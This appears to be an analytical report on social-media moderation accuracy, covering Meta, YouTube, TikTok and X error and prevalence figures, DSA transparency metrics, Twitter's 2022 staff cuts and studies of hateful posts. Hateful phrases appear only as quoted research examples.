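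## What do platforms' own error figures show?

Platforms' own figures usually make moderation look more accurate than outside tests do, and some seem to contradict each other. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one to two in ten of its removals might be mistakes. In December it reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of content. Both can be true, because the first figure is a share of what Meta removed and the second is a share of everything people posted.

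### Wrongful removals at Meta

The January estimate covers December 2024, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. It excludes Meta's action against large-scale spam attacks, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The lower figure, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), covers July to September 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in those months, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. Meta reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

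A platform can wrongly remove only a small share of all content even if many of its removals are mistakes. Suppose people post a million items and Meta removes 1% of them, or 10,000. If 10% of those removals are mistakes, Meta has wrongly removed 1,000 items, or 0.1% of everything posted. If 20% are mistakes, the share is 0.2%. A company that removed only 2,500 of the million items and got 40% of those removals wrong would also have wrongly removed 0.1%.

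The number of mistakes is still large. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. If "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion items, these removals were less than 0.03% of everything posted, well below the 0.1% Meta announced.

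Meta's error rate may have fallen from between 10% and 20% to about 10% during 2025, but the two estimates do not necessarily cover the same removals. The newer measure covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Precision has since changed little on Facebook and improved on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

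Meta also announced that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%. A company that removes half as many posts with the same precision will make half as many mistakes. Meta removed less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025, and it had not yet published any global figures for its mistakes. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better decisions and how much from removing less content.

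Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If mistakes doubled on both platforms from the previous quarter's level, Meta would have wrongly removed about 570,000 extra items a day. A week at that rate would have raised the quarter's total of wrongful removals by only about 8%.

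### Spam and threats in the same average

Meta's overall precision depends mostly on the kinds of content it removes most often. On Facebook, it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content that involve violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025).

The precision figures Meta has publicised are averages for a whole platform, so they can't show how often it mistakes political anger for a threat. Suppose Meta removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Its overall precision would be 91%, even though four in ten of the removals for violence and incitement would be mistakes. Meta recognises this problem, and when it estimates the number of wrongful removals, it measures precision separately for each type of violation wherever it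 has enough samples.

Meta measures precision by having people review a sample of removed items and label each as breaking its rules or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks ties. This review catches careless decisions and software errors, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the labellers would make too. A labeller working from the same criteria as the two reviewers in the Kishida case would probably have counted that removal as correct.

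### When prevalence rises without more harmful content

Precision covers only what Meta removed. Meta uses prevalence to measure what it missed. Prevalence is the share of content views that fall on rule-breaking posts. Meta samples views and has the content labelled, so changes in labelling can change the result.

On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work, and has not reported that people saw more nudity. When the same measure rose earlier in the year, Meta said explicitly that views of such content had not increased.

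The figures for bullying and harassment, the category closest to personal abuse of politicians, have had the same problem. Reported prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March. It rose again in the third quarter, largely because of the reviewer training. A reader who saw only the published figures could easily think the second rise meant that abuse had got worse.

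A change in the rules can have a similar effect. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that Meta's stable figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because the company had just changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech. The objection is sound in principle, since a platform that moved from the broad definition in *HateDay* to Twitter's own policy would report less than half as much hate speech even if the posts stayed the same.

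Meta is now changing the method again. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that the company's newer systems make fewer mistakes than people on some tasks. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Those reports showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that found content its older systems had missed, but part of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

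### How a platform can find 97% first and miss most hate

For years Facebook's best-known figure on hate speech was its proactive rate, the share of posts it acted on that it had found before any user reported them. The rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook began publishing it to more than 97% in 2021, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021).

Facebook published that article in response to a leak. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of internal documents, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them in the autumn of 2021. In a document from March of that year, employees estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech, and on about 0.6% of violence and incitement. According to the Journal, the hate speech estimate meant that the posts automated systems removed had accounted for 3 to 5%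 of the views that hate speech received. In 2019 another employee had estimated that share at 2%.

These estimates are compatible with a proactive rate of 97%. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful comments. Software removes 390 of them, and user reports lead to the removal of 10 more. The proactive rate is 390 out of 400, or 97.5%, while 9,600 of the comments stay up. If the company ignored user reports, its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

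Facebook objected that the leaked percentages covered only removals by software and ignored its other measures, such as showing hateful posts to fewer people. It preferred to cite prevalence, which it said had fallen by almost half. Both figures could be right, because prevalence is the share of all content views that are of hate speech, and it can be tiny even if Facebook removes hardly any of that speech. Facebook also conceded in its article that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

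The leaked estimates are more than five years old and predate the language models that Meta has since introduced, so they are poor evidence of how much hate Facebook removes today. But the proactive rate still leaves out harmful posts that a platform fails to remove. TikTok reported a rate of 99.1% for the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and this too is a percentage of the videos that TikTok removed.

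### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without human review. It chose to remove more harmless videos rather than leave up more harmful ones, and said openly that it was accepting lower accuracy. YouTube published the results in its transparency reports for 2020.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
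|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. If appeals had grown only because there were more removals, the success rate should have stayed near 25%. Most likely, a larger share of the removals were mistakes, as YouTube had expected. By September the company was bringing reviewers back.

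This was not a controlled experiment. YouTube had software remove videos especially readily in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled, so the mix of removed videos changed. It also generally gave no penalty strikes for videos that software removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. The 1.4% is a minimum, because an unknown number of the roughly 11 million removals that nobody appealed were also wrong.

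YouTube probably also caught more harmful videos, given how many more videos it removed overall, but confirming that would take a count of the harmful videos still online, which the figures don't include.

### What appeals can reveal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of removals, appeals and restorations in the European Union for the first half of 2025. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

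| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Appeals as a share of removals | Restorations as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 4% | 27% |
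| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 9% | 35% |

Software made most removals overall, but few of those for bullying or violence. Many wrongful removals in these two categories must therefore have involved a human decision, unless the software was wrong far more often than human reviewers. Spam accounts for nearly half of all removals, so the total is again a poor guide to how Facebook handles abuse.

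Meta restored 12% of appealed posts that it had removed for hateful conduct, compared with 55% of those removed for nudity. The software that detects nudity may be much less precise than the software that detects hateful conduct, people may appeal for different reasons, or Meta may find it easier to recognise a harmless photograph than a harmless joke about immigrants. The counts don't show how much each of these contributes to the difference. The percentages are approximate because some of the appeals and restorations concern posts that Meta removed before January.

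The true error rate could be lower or higher than the restoration rate. For hateful conduct, Meta restored 2.5% as many posts as it removed. If people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did, the error rate would be closer to 12%. Their cases were probably weaker on average, which would put the rate between 2.5% and 12%, though this assumes that Meta decided every appeal correctly. Meta describes restorations as only a rough indicator of accuracy, because some restored posts did break a rule and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

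Meta has also used a measure it calls the automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. The rates for all 24 languages were above the overall figure, probably because the 4.1% includes much more than posts. Facebook's automated systems closed 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, over five times the number of posts they removed.

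Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. A low rate in Slovenian could mean that the software makes few mistakes, that few Slovenian speakers appeal, or that reviewers of Slovenian posts rarely change a decision.

Facebook users who had reported posts appealed Meta's decisions to leave them up 1.94 million times, and Meta then removed about 190,000 posts, or 10%. Independent bodies can reach very different results. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026).

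These decisions came from several companies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as the platforms it covers, but not X. People who bring such cases are persistent and probably choose their clearest examples, so platforms are unlikely to be wrong about 70% of all the hate speech reports they reject. The result is still troubling because the platforms had already been told about these posts, and an outside reviewer thought most of their decisions were wrong.

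### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They must also submit a statement to a public database for each moderation decision, giving the reason for it and whether they used automation.

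At first companies could largely choose their own indicator of accuracy. Meta gave its overturn rate, while X listed how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. Since the second half of 2025 they have had to report accuracy, precision and recall on a common template. The companies published the first results in February 2026, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected them in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

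| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

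The companies did not report the last column, but it follows from the other three if each company calculated them from a single set of items. Let *v* be the share of items in the set that broke a rule. The system's errors are the violations it missed plus the harmless items it flagged, so:

1 − accuracy = *v* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For X, the left side is 0.0116 and the bracket is about 0.0155, so *v* is about 0.75. This would mean that three-quarters of the posts break X's rules, which isn't true of the platform as a whole. X must therefore have calculated its figures mostly on posts that its software, staff or users had already flagged, or used different sets of posts for different figures. Either way, its recall of 98.7% doesn't mean that it finds 98.7% of the rule-breaking posts on the platform.

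TikTok's figures imply an even more selective set, probably because of how it measured recall. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these decisions. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision in the table. TikTok's reported recall is therefore probably the share of the violations it caught that software handled alone, so a threat it never caught would not lower the figure.

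Facebook's recall of 52% is lower than these results but may be more informative. Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample in which less than 1% of items broke a rule, as one would expect of ordinary traffic. If so, Facebook was reporting that its automated systems missed nearly half of all violations. Their accuracy still rounds to 100% because violations are so rare. The 52% covers violations of every kind, so it can't be compared with the leaked estimate of 3 to 5% for hate speech.

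YouTube's 0.15% is so low that it probably reflects an unusual definition. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions on users' content on its own initiative in the EU in those six months. If software was responsible for even half of them, a recall of 0.15% would imply ten billion rule-breaking items.

The template also asks for results in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram reported all 24 and X reported seven, while TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. A member of parliament in Estonia could look up Facebook's figures for Estonian, but TikTok's figures for Estonia would mix posts in Estonian, Russian and English.

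The European Commission expected the template to allow consistency checks between the reports and the public database (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo and colleagues ran such checks. Facebook's two totals for actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules were fairly close, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. TikTok's were 259 million and 169 million. X reported 21 million such actions but entered none of them in the database. It also marked nearly all the decisions it did enter as made without automation, even though it made them almost instantly after the posts appeared.

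Platforms published a second round of reports in August 2026, but one company's totals can be hard to compare over time. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025). It removed about 104 million in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software alone, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok began counting comments between the two periods, so the nearly fourfold increase doesn't show that it became stricter.

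## What happened when Twitter cut its moderation staff in 2022?

Twitter announced layoffs of about half its employees within two weeks of Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022, and its new head of trust and safety said the company was relying more on automation. Posts attacking people with slurs were about 50% more common over the following months than before the takeover. But the rise began just before Musk bought the company, and so much else changed at the same time that nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from the cuts or from automation.

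### The cuts

Musk completed the purchase on 27 October and fired several top executives, including Vijaya Gadde, the chief lawyer. She and Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, had led the company's work on content moderation. Roth left soon afterwards. *Hate Speech on Elon Musk's Twitter*, an analysis by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, gives dates for most of what followed.

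| Date (2022) | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 October | Musk takes over |
| 4 November | Musk announces 3,700 layoffs |
| 12 November | Musk fires 80% of contract workers |
| 18 November | Musk announces a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach" |
| 24 November | Musk announces an amnesty for suspended accounts |

Hundreds more employees left after Musk told staff to commit to long hours. The amnesty covered accounts that had not broken the law or engaged in "egregious spam", so people whom Twitter had banned for hate speech could return. The company also disbanded the council of outside advisers that it had consulted on moderation. The team that enforced the ban on child sexual abuse material across the Asia-Pacific region reportedly had one person left, according to Perrino (2022), in *What’s Going on With Twitter’s Trust & Safety Policy?*

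### What Ella Irwin told Reuters

Roth's successor, Ella Irwin, spoke to Reuters on 1 December in the first interview by any Twitter executive since the takeover. Paul and Dang (2022), in *Exclusive-Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges*, report that Twitter was relying heavily on automation, had dropped certain manual reviews, and favoured restricting the distribution of some tweets over removing them. Irwin said Musk thought the company had depended too much on slow, labour-intensive human reviews. He had encouraged her team to "take more risks, move fast, get the platform safe".

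Irwin's detailed examples all concerned child safety. Twitter had begun automatically taking down tweets reported by trusted people with a record of accurate reports. A researcher on child abuse material said that some content now disappeared as little as 30 seconds after she reported it. This kind of automation relies on who sent the report, so it doesn't need a classifier to assess the tweet. Twitter was also restricting hashtags and search results often used to find abuse, regardless of the effect on "benign uses" of the same terms. Irwin said that past concerns about those effects were gone.

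For hate speech, the main change was reach restriction. Twitter would leave up certain tweets that broke its rules but keep them out of places such as the home timeline and search results. But Twitter had already written reach restriction into its hateful conduct policy before the takeover, and former employees told Reuters that the company had been planning some of the other changes since 2021.

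Irwin gave no error rates for the new automated decisions or the manual reviews they replaced, so the interview does not show whether Twitter was making more mistakes or only making decisions faster. She also declined to say how many people had left her department. She said the layoffs had not significantly affected the staff and contractors working on safety, while two people familiar with the cuts told Reuters that more than half of the safety engineering unit had gone.

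### The staffing figures X gave to regulators

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to obtain figures from the company and published them in January 2024. They compare staffing just before the takeover with staffing at the end of May 2023.

| Role | Before the takeover | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
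| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The total number of moderators fell by about 13%, much less than headlines about Twitter's workforce suggested. Digital Planet's figure of an 80% cut in contract workers can't apply to outsourced moderators, unless Twitter replaced nearly all of those it cut within six months. The deepest cut was to the engineers who build and maintain automated systems. Twitter was therefore relying more on its software while employing far fewer people to check and improve it.

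The company also told the Commissioner that its median response time to reports of hateful conduct had grown by 20% for tweets and 75% for direct messages. Having fewer reviewers would be expected to lengthen waits, but the 20% increase for tweets is modest, and response times don't show whether the decisions were right.

X kept cutting its moderation staff. Its first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in the autumn of 2023, listed 2,294 moderators. By the following spring, according to the European Commission, that number had fallen by almost 20%, and the moderators covered seven of the EU's languages instead of eleven. A Dutch or Polish politician cannot assume that someone who reads her language well will review a threat written in it.

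### Counting posts and counting views

Within a month of the takeover, Musk and his critics were citing figures that seemed to contradict each other. On 23 November he tweeted that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from the level before a spike in late October. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted tweets rather than views. It found that in the week before Musk's announcement, tweets containing anti-Black slurs were three times as common as in the month before the takeover, and tweets containing a slur for gay men were up 31%.

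Both could be right. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful tweets in a week, and these average 100 views each, for a total of 100,000. The next week people post 1,500, but the platform keeps them out of search and timelines, so they average only 40 views each. Hateful tweets have risen by half, while total views of them have fallen by 40%, to 60,000. A policy of restricting reach should produce this pattern if it works.

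Outsiders could not check whether it had worked. Perrino points out that researchers had no access to the view data behind Musk's chart, and that the data they did have didn't show any action Twitter took to limit a tweet's reach. Musk said the company would publish weekly reports.

If tweets with the slur for gay men rose by 31% while views of them fell by a third, as Musk claimed for hate speech in general, the average tweet must have lost about half its views. For the anti-Black slurs, average views would have had to fall by 78%. Musk's figure wasn't specific to these slurs, so these calculations only give a sense of how strong the restrictions would have to be. Drops that large should also have appeared in other data, such as likes.

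### Why slur counts mislead

Many tweets that contain a slur are not hateful, because people also quote slurs to condemn them, use them ironically or reclaim them. Digital Planet looked at the 20 most retweeted tweets matching its search terms in each period and found that most did not use the terms hatefully. Its count of tweets matching antisemitic terms peaked in October 2022, just before and during the week of the takeover. Many users were then protesting against antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West, and counting words alone makes such protests look like a surge in antisemitism.

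The choice of comparison week can reverse the result. Digital Planet counted 29,427 matching tweets in the week of 31 October and reported a 52% rise from what it called the peak before Musk, a week in August with 19,343. But the count was 39,700 in the week of 24 October, so it had fallen by 26% in a week.

Digital Planet's manual review is more informative than these totals, but it is small. Among the 20 most retweeted tweets on the antisemitic theme, its staff judged 2 hateful before the takeover and 8 afterwards. On the anti-LGBTQ+ theme, the number rose from 1 to 6. The earlier period lasted eight months and the later ones only weeks, which could explain some of the difference, because a tweet needs far more retweets to reach the top 20 over eight months than over two weeks.

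Researchers must also decide which words to count. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), a study of how users interacted around hateful tweets, started with Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs and narrowed it to 32 after trial searches. A different selection could easily have produced a different trend, and searching for slurs misses hate expressed in coded language.

A slur count can still show a change in abuse over time if the proportion of harmless uses stays the same. That proportion was unlikely to stay the same in November 2022, when users were arguing about slurs on Twitter and some were posting them to see what the new owner would allow.

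### Eighteen months of posts

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) dealt with several of these problems in *X under Musk's leadership*. They followed English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, covering almost ten months before the purchase and more than seven after it.

The researchers began with posts that contained a term from a list of hateful words, taken from five random five-minute periods each day. They then discarded posts that Google's Perspective scored below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexually explicit content. When they read 100 posts that had merely matched the word list, 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 out of 100 after filtering. The final sample contained about 3,000 posts, which they scaled up to estimate weekly totals.

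To check whether people were just posting more overall, they also collected posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell". The percentages in the table are calculated from the averages they report.

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts per week | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Ordinary posts per week | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts per week | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
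| Likes per hateful post | 2.4 | 2.7 | +13% |
| Posts with a racist slur per week | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur per week | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur per week | 115 | 418 | +263% |

The increase in hateful posts was therefore much larger than the increase in posting overall. The biggest spike came in April 2023, when Bud Light advertised its beer with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender woman, but the increase was still 44% without the worst week. The figures for the three slurs also exclude each slur's worst week.

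*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that hate speech roughly doubled. The later, smaller estimate is better because the earlier study covered only one month on either side of the purchase and its word list included an insult about intellectual disability. Hickey and colleagues dropped that word in the later study because it often appeared in hostile posts that did not attack any particular group.

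The likes provide a rough test of Musk's claim about views. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, but in posts from 2023, likes and views were fairly strongly correlated (0.61). If Twitter had been hiding hateful posts well enough to halve their views, likes per post should have dropped, but they rose slightly. This is indirect evidence against a lasting fall in the reach of hateful posts, but it doesn't rule out a brief fall in November 2022.

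The growth in total likes is harder to interpret. Likes on hateful posts doubled according to the paper's abstract, but rose 70% according to its results section. For ordinary posts, the rise is 4% in the introduction, 24% in the results section, and 32% when calculated from the weekly averages printed there. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with ordinary users also rose after the acquisition. Likes on hateful posts probably grew more than likes on other posts, but it is unclear how much more.

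The study also measures only a small part of the hate on the platform. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of tweets from September 2022 implied about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages. Hickey and colleagues estimate about 3,200 a week in English alone, and three slurs account for the vast majority of the hateful posts they counted. Coded hate, or hate in Japanese or Spanish, could have changed differently. Their comparison with ordinary posts is weaker after the purchase because X cut off their access to its data partway through the work. For 2023, the comparison uses posts from only one five-minute period a day.

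### Did automation cause the rise?

Hateful posts increased just before Musk took over, and the first mass layoffs came a week after he did, which makes it hard to blame the increase on automation or the layoffs. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have started posting more hateful content because they expected the looser moderation Musk had promised.

The earlier team also removed too few hateful tweets for stopping removals to explain much of the rise. At most 20% of the hateful tweets from September 2022 disappeared over the next five months. If people post 100 hateful tweets a week and the company removes 20, 80 stay up. If it then stops removing any, all 100 stay up, a 25% increase. For the end of removals to account for a 50% rise, the old team would have had to remove a third of hateful tweets and the new one none.

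This calculation has gaps. The audit missed the fastest removals, and software may have caught open slurs more often than other kinds of hate. The old team also suspended accounts, which kept those users from posting more slurs. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the rise came from people posting more hate, and a smaller part from Twitter leaving more of it up.

Several other changes could have led people to post more. Twitter reinstated influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate. Some users left for rivals such as Mastodon, and environmental activists who stayed became less active, which changed the mix of active users. The United States held midterm elections in November 2022. In April 2023 the company deleted its specific protections for transgender people from the hateful conduct policy, which probably would have led it to remove fewer transphobic posts even with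 the same staff and software.

Automation could have raised or lowered the count of hateful posts, depending on whether Twitter let software remove the posts that people used to review or left them up. Irwin didn't say in the interview which it chose for hate speech. The studies of the takeover count hateful posts that people could still find, so they also can't show how many harmless posts Twitter wrongly removed, a kind of error it had openly decided to accept in its search restrictions.

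Twitter reduced human review, and overt hate on the platform increased and stayed higher for at least seven months. The cuts may have helped keep it high, especially by slowing responses to reports. Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim, because they could not see what the company had changed internally or when.

### Reporting posts to see what happens

With less data available, outside groups turned to a simpler test. They report posts that seem to break X's rules and check later whether the posts are still up.

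In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) repeatedly found that X left up most of the hateful posts it reported. In June, CCDH said that X had failed to act on 99% of the hateful posts it had reported from verified accounts, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023). At the end of August, CCDH reported 300 posts from 100 accounts, and 259 of them (86%) were still up a week later. On 31 October, it reported another 200 posts, including Holocaust denial and calls for violence, and 196 were still visible after a week, according to Fortune (2023).

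X accused CCDH of making false claims and misrepresenting how many people had seen the posts, and it sued the group. X had a reasonable point about what the tests measure, because a post that stays online may have lost most of its audience. CCDH's *After Facing Public Blowback, X Continues Content Moderation Failure* (2023) rechecked the 300 posts in mid-September, after the press had covered them, and counted only 98 still up. That number apparently leaves out 100 others whose visibility X had limited. On this evidence, X could act on most of the posts but did so only after the publicity.

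The results since then are mixed. The Algemeiner's *X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (2025) describes another CCDH study, conducted with the Jewish Council for Public Affairs. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank, reported 30 anti-Muslim posts to X. X had removed 11 of them by 9 March, according to Middle East Eye. The 30 came from the 25,348 Islamophobic posts that CSOH counted over six days in *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online*.

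These percentages can't be read as a trend, because the posts and waiting times varied between tests. The groups also chose the posts and judged for themselves whether they broke the rules, and samples that campaigners assemble to show a failure will tend to show one. The tests do establish that X often leaves up openly hateful posts after they are reported. This is a failure in how X responds to reports, and even a perfect classifier would not fix it if the company ignored the results.

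### Faster reviews in Britain

X has since promised to respond more quickly, at least in the United Kingdom. In May 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, accepted X's commitment to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within a fixed maximum time (Ofcom, 2026).

X said it met its targets in the first quarter. Ofcom nevertheless said in October that it remained concerned about how X handled illegal hate, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Both can be true because the targets measure how quickly X reviews reports, not how accurately. X could meet them by rejecting every report within an hour. An average can also hide long delays. If X reviewed 90 of every 100 reports in five hours and the other ten after eight days, the average would still be just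 under 24 hours.

The targets apply only to reports made through X's special tool for content that is illegal in Britain. Researchers at British Future, a think tank, found about 30 posts that racially abused Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, many of them with the N-word. They reported all of them under X's ordinary category for hate, abuse or harassment, and X declined to act on most, according to IBTimes UK's *X Under Fire After Dozens of Racist N-Word and P-Word Posts*. Such reports don't count towards the targets, even though a user who sees racist abuse would naturally choose that category.

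### "Burn the mosques"

In October 2026 CSOH published a larger test that bears more directly on X's automated systems. *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* used X's own search page to find 464 posts that accounts based in the United States had made between 10 January and 9 September.

| Type of post | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes Muslims as vermin, parasites, a cancer or similar | 194 | 42% |
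| Calls for people to burn mosques | 160 | 34% |
| Calls for people to kill Muslims | 110 | 24% |

The posts contained phrases such as "burn the mosques" and "kill Muslims", which even a crude word list would match. None used coded language or altered spellings. The researchers first checked whether X had acted on such posts without a report, then reported all 464 and checked how it responded. CSOH concluded that X enforced its own rules inconsistently.

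The first part of the test can't measure recall, because a search finds only posts that are still online and the sample therefore excluded anything X had already removed. The researchers could have found the same 464 posts whether X had caught 90% of such posts or hardly any. Those 464 are still clear misses, and the calculation behind X's reported recall of 98.7% may not have included misses of this kind.

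Tonneau and colleagues' search for similar phrases showed that most posts containing them may not be violent hate, since people also write "burn the mosques" when they quote a threat or condemn one. X should therefore not delete every match. Software can find the matches in seconds, but somebody has to read them, and X has fewer people to do that than Twitter had before the takeover.

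## How has reliance on classifiers changed at Meta and TikTok?

In January 2025, Meta cut back its automated search for hate and harassment because too many removals were mistakes, and relied more on users to find such posts. Removals of abusive posts that Meta had found itself then fell by about half. In March 2026, it reversed direction and announced that language models would take over much of the work of its human reviewers. The effect of this second change is much less clear, because Meta says its models make fewer mistakes than people, while some of its staff describe a mess. TikTok has cut moderators in several countries since 2024 while relying more on software.

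| | Meta, January 2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies less on | Classifiers that act before anyone reports a post | Outside human reviewers |
| Relies more on | User reports | Large language models |
| Rules | Looser on hateful conduct | Unchanged |
| Stated aim | Fewer wrongful removals | Fewer mistakes and more severe violations caught |

### Waiting for someone to complain

Meta's chief executive announced the first change in a video. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that governments and "legacy media" had pushed for more and more censorship, and that Meta should return to its roots in free expression. A more practical reason was Meta's estimate that one or two in ten of its removals might be mistakes. Critics of platform censorship had long complained about such mistakes. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition that automated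 flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and noted reports that some had suppressed LGBTQ+ content.

Meta kept searching for illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Meta also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

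Additional signals can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, whereas a higher threshold reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations. Waiting for a report has a stronger effect in the same direction, since an unreported post can then stay up whatever its score. Yet Meta considered its software good enough to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report, so it evidently could still look for such posts.

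This was a partial return to user reports, which Facebook's moderation mainly relied on in 2016, according to Meta. The company built its detection technology to change that.

Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time. Users may now accuse people of "mental illness" or "abnormality" because of their gender or sexual orientation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. A post calling a gay minister mentally ill could therefore have broken the rules in December 2024 but been allowed two months later, so we can't infer anything about the classifier from a fall in removals of such posts.

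### Where 18 million removals went

The campaign group CCDH used Meta's transparency reports to compare the six months before the change with the six months after. The figures cover violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. The first two rows below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the other rows are derived from those two.

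| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals Meta began itself | 35 million | 17.2 million | −51% |
| Removals after user reports | 3 million | 3.5 million | +17% |
| All removals | 38 million | 20.7 million | −46% |
| Share that Meta found first | 92% | 83% | |

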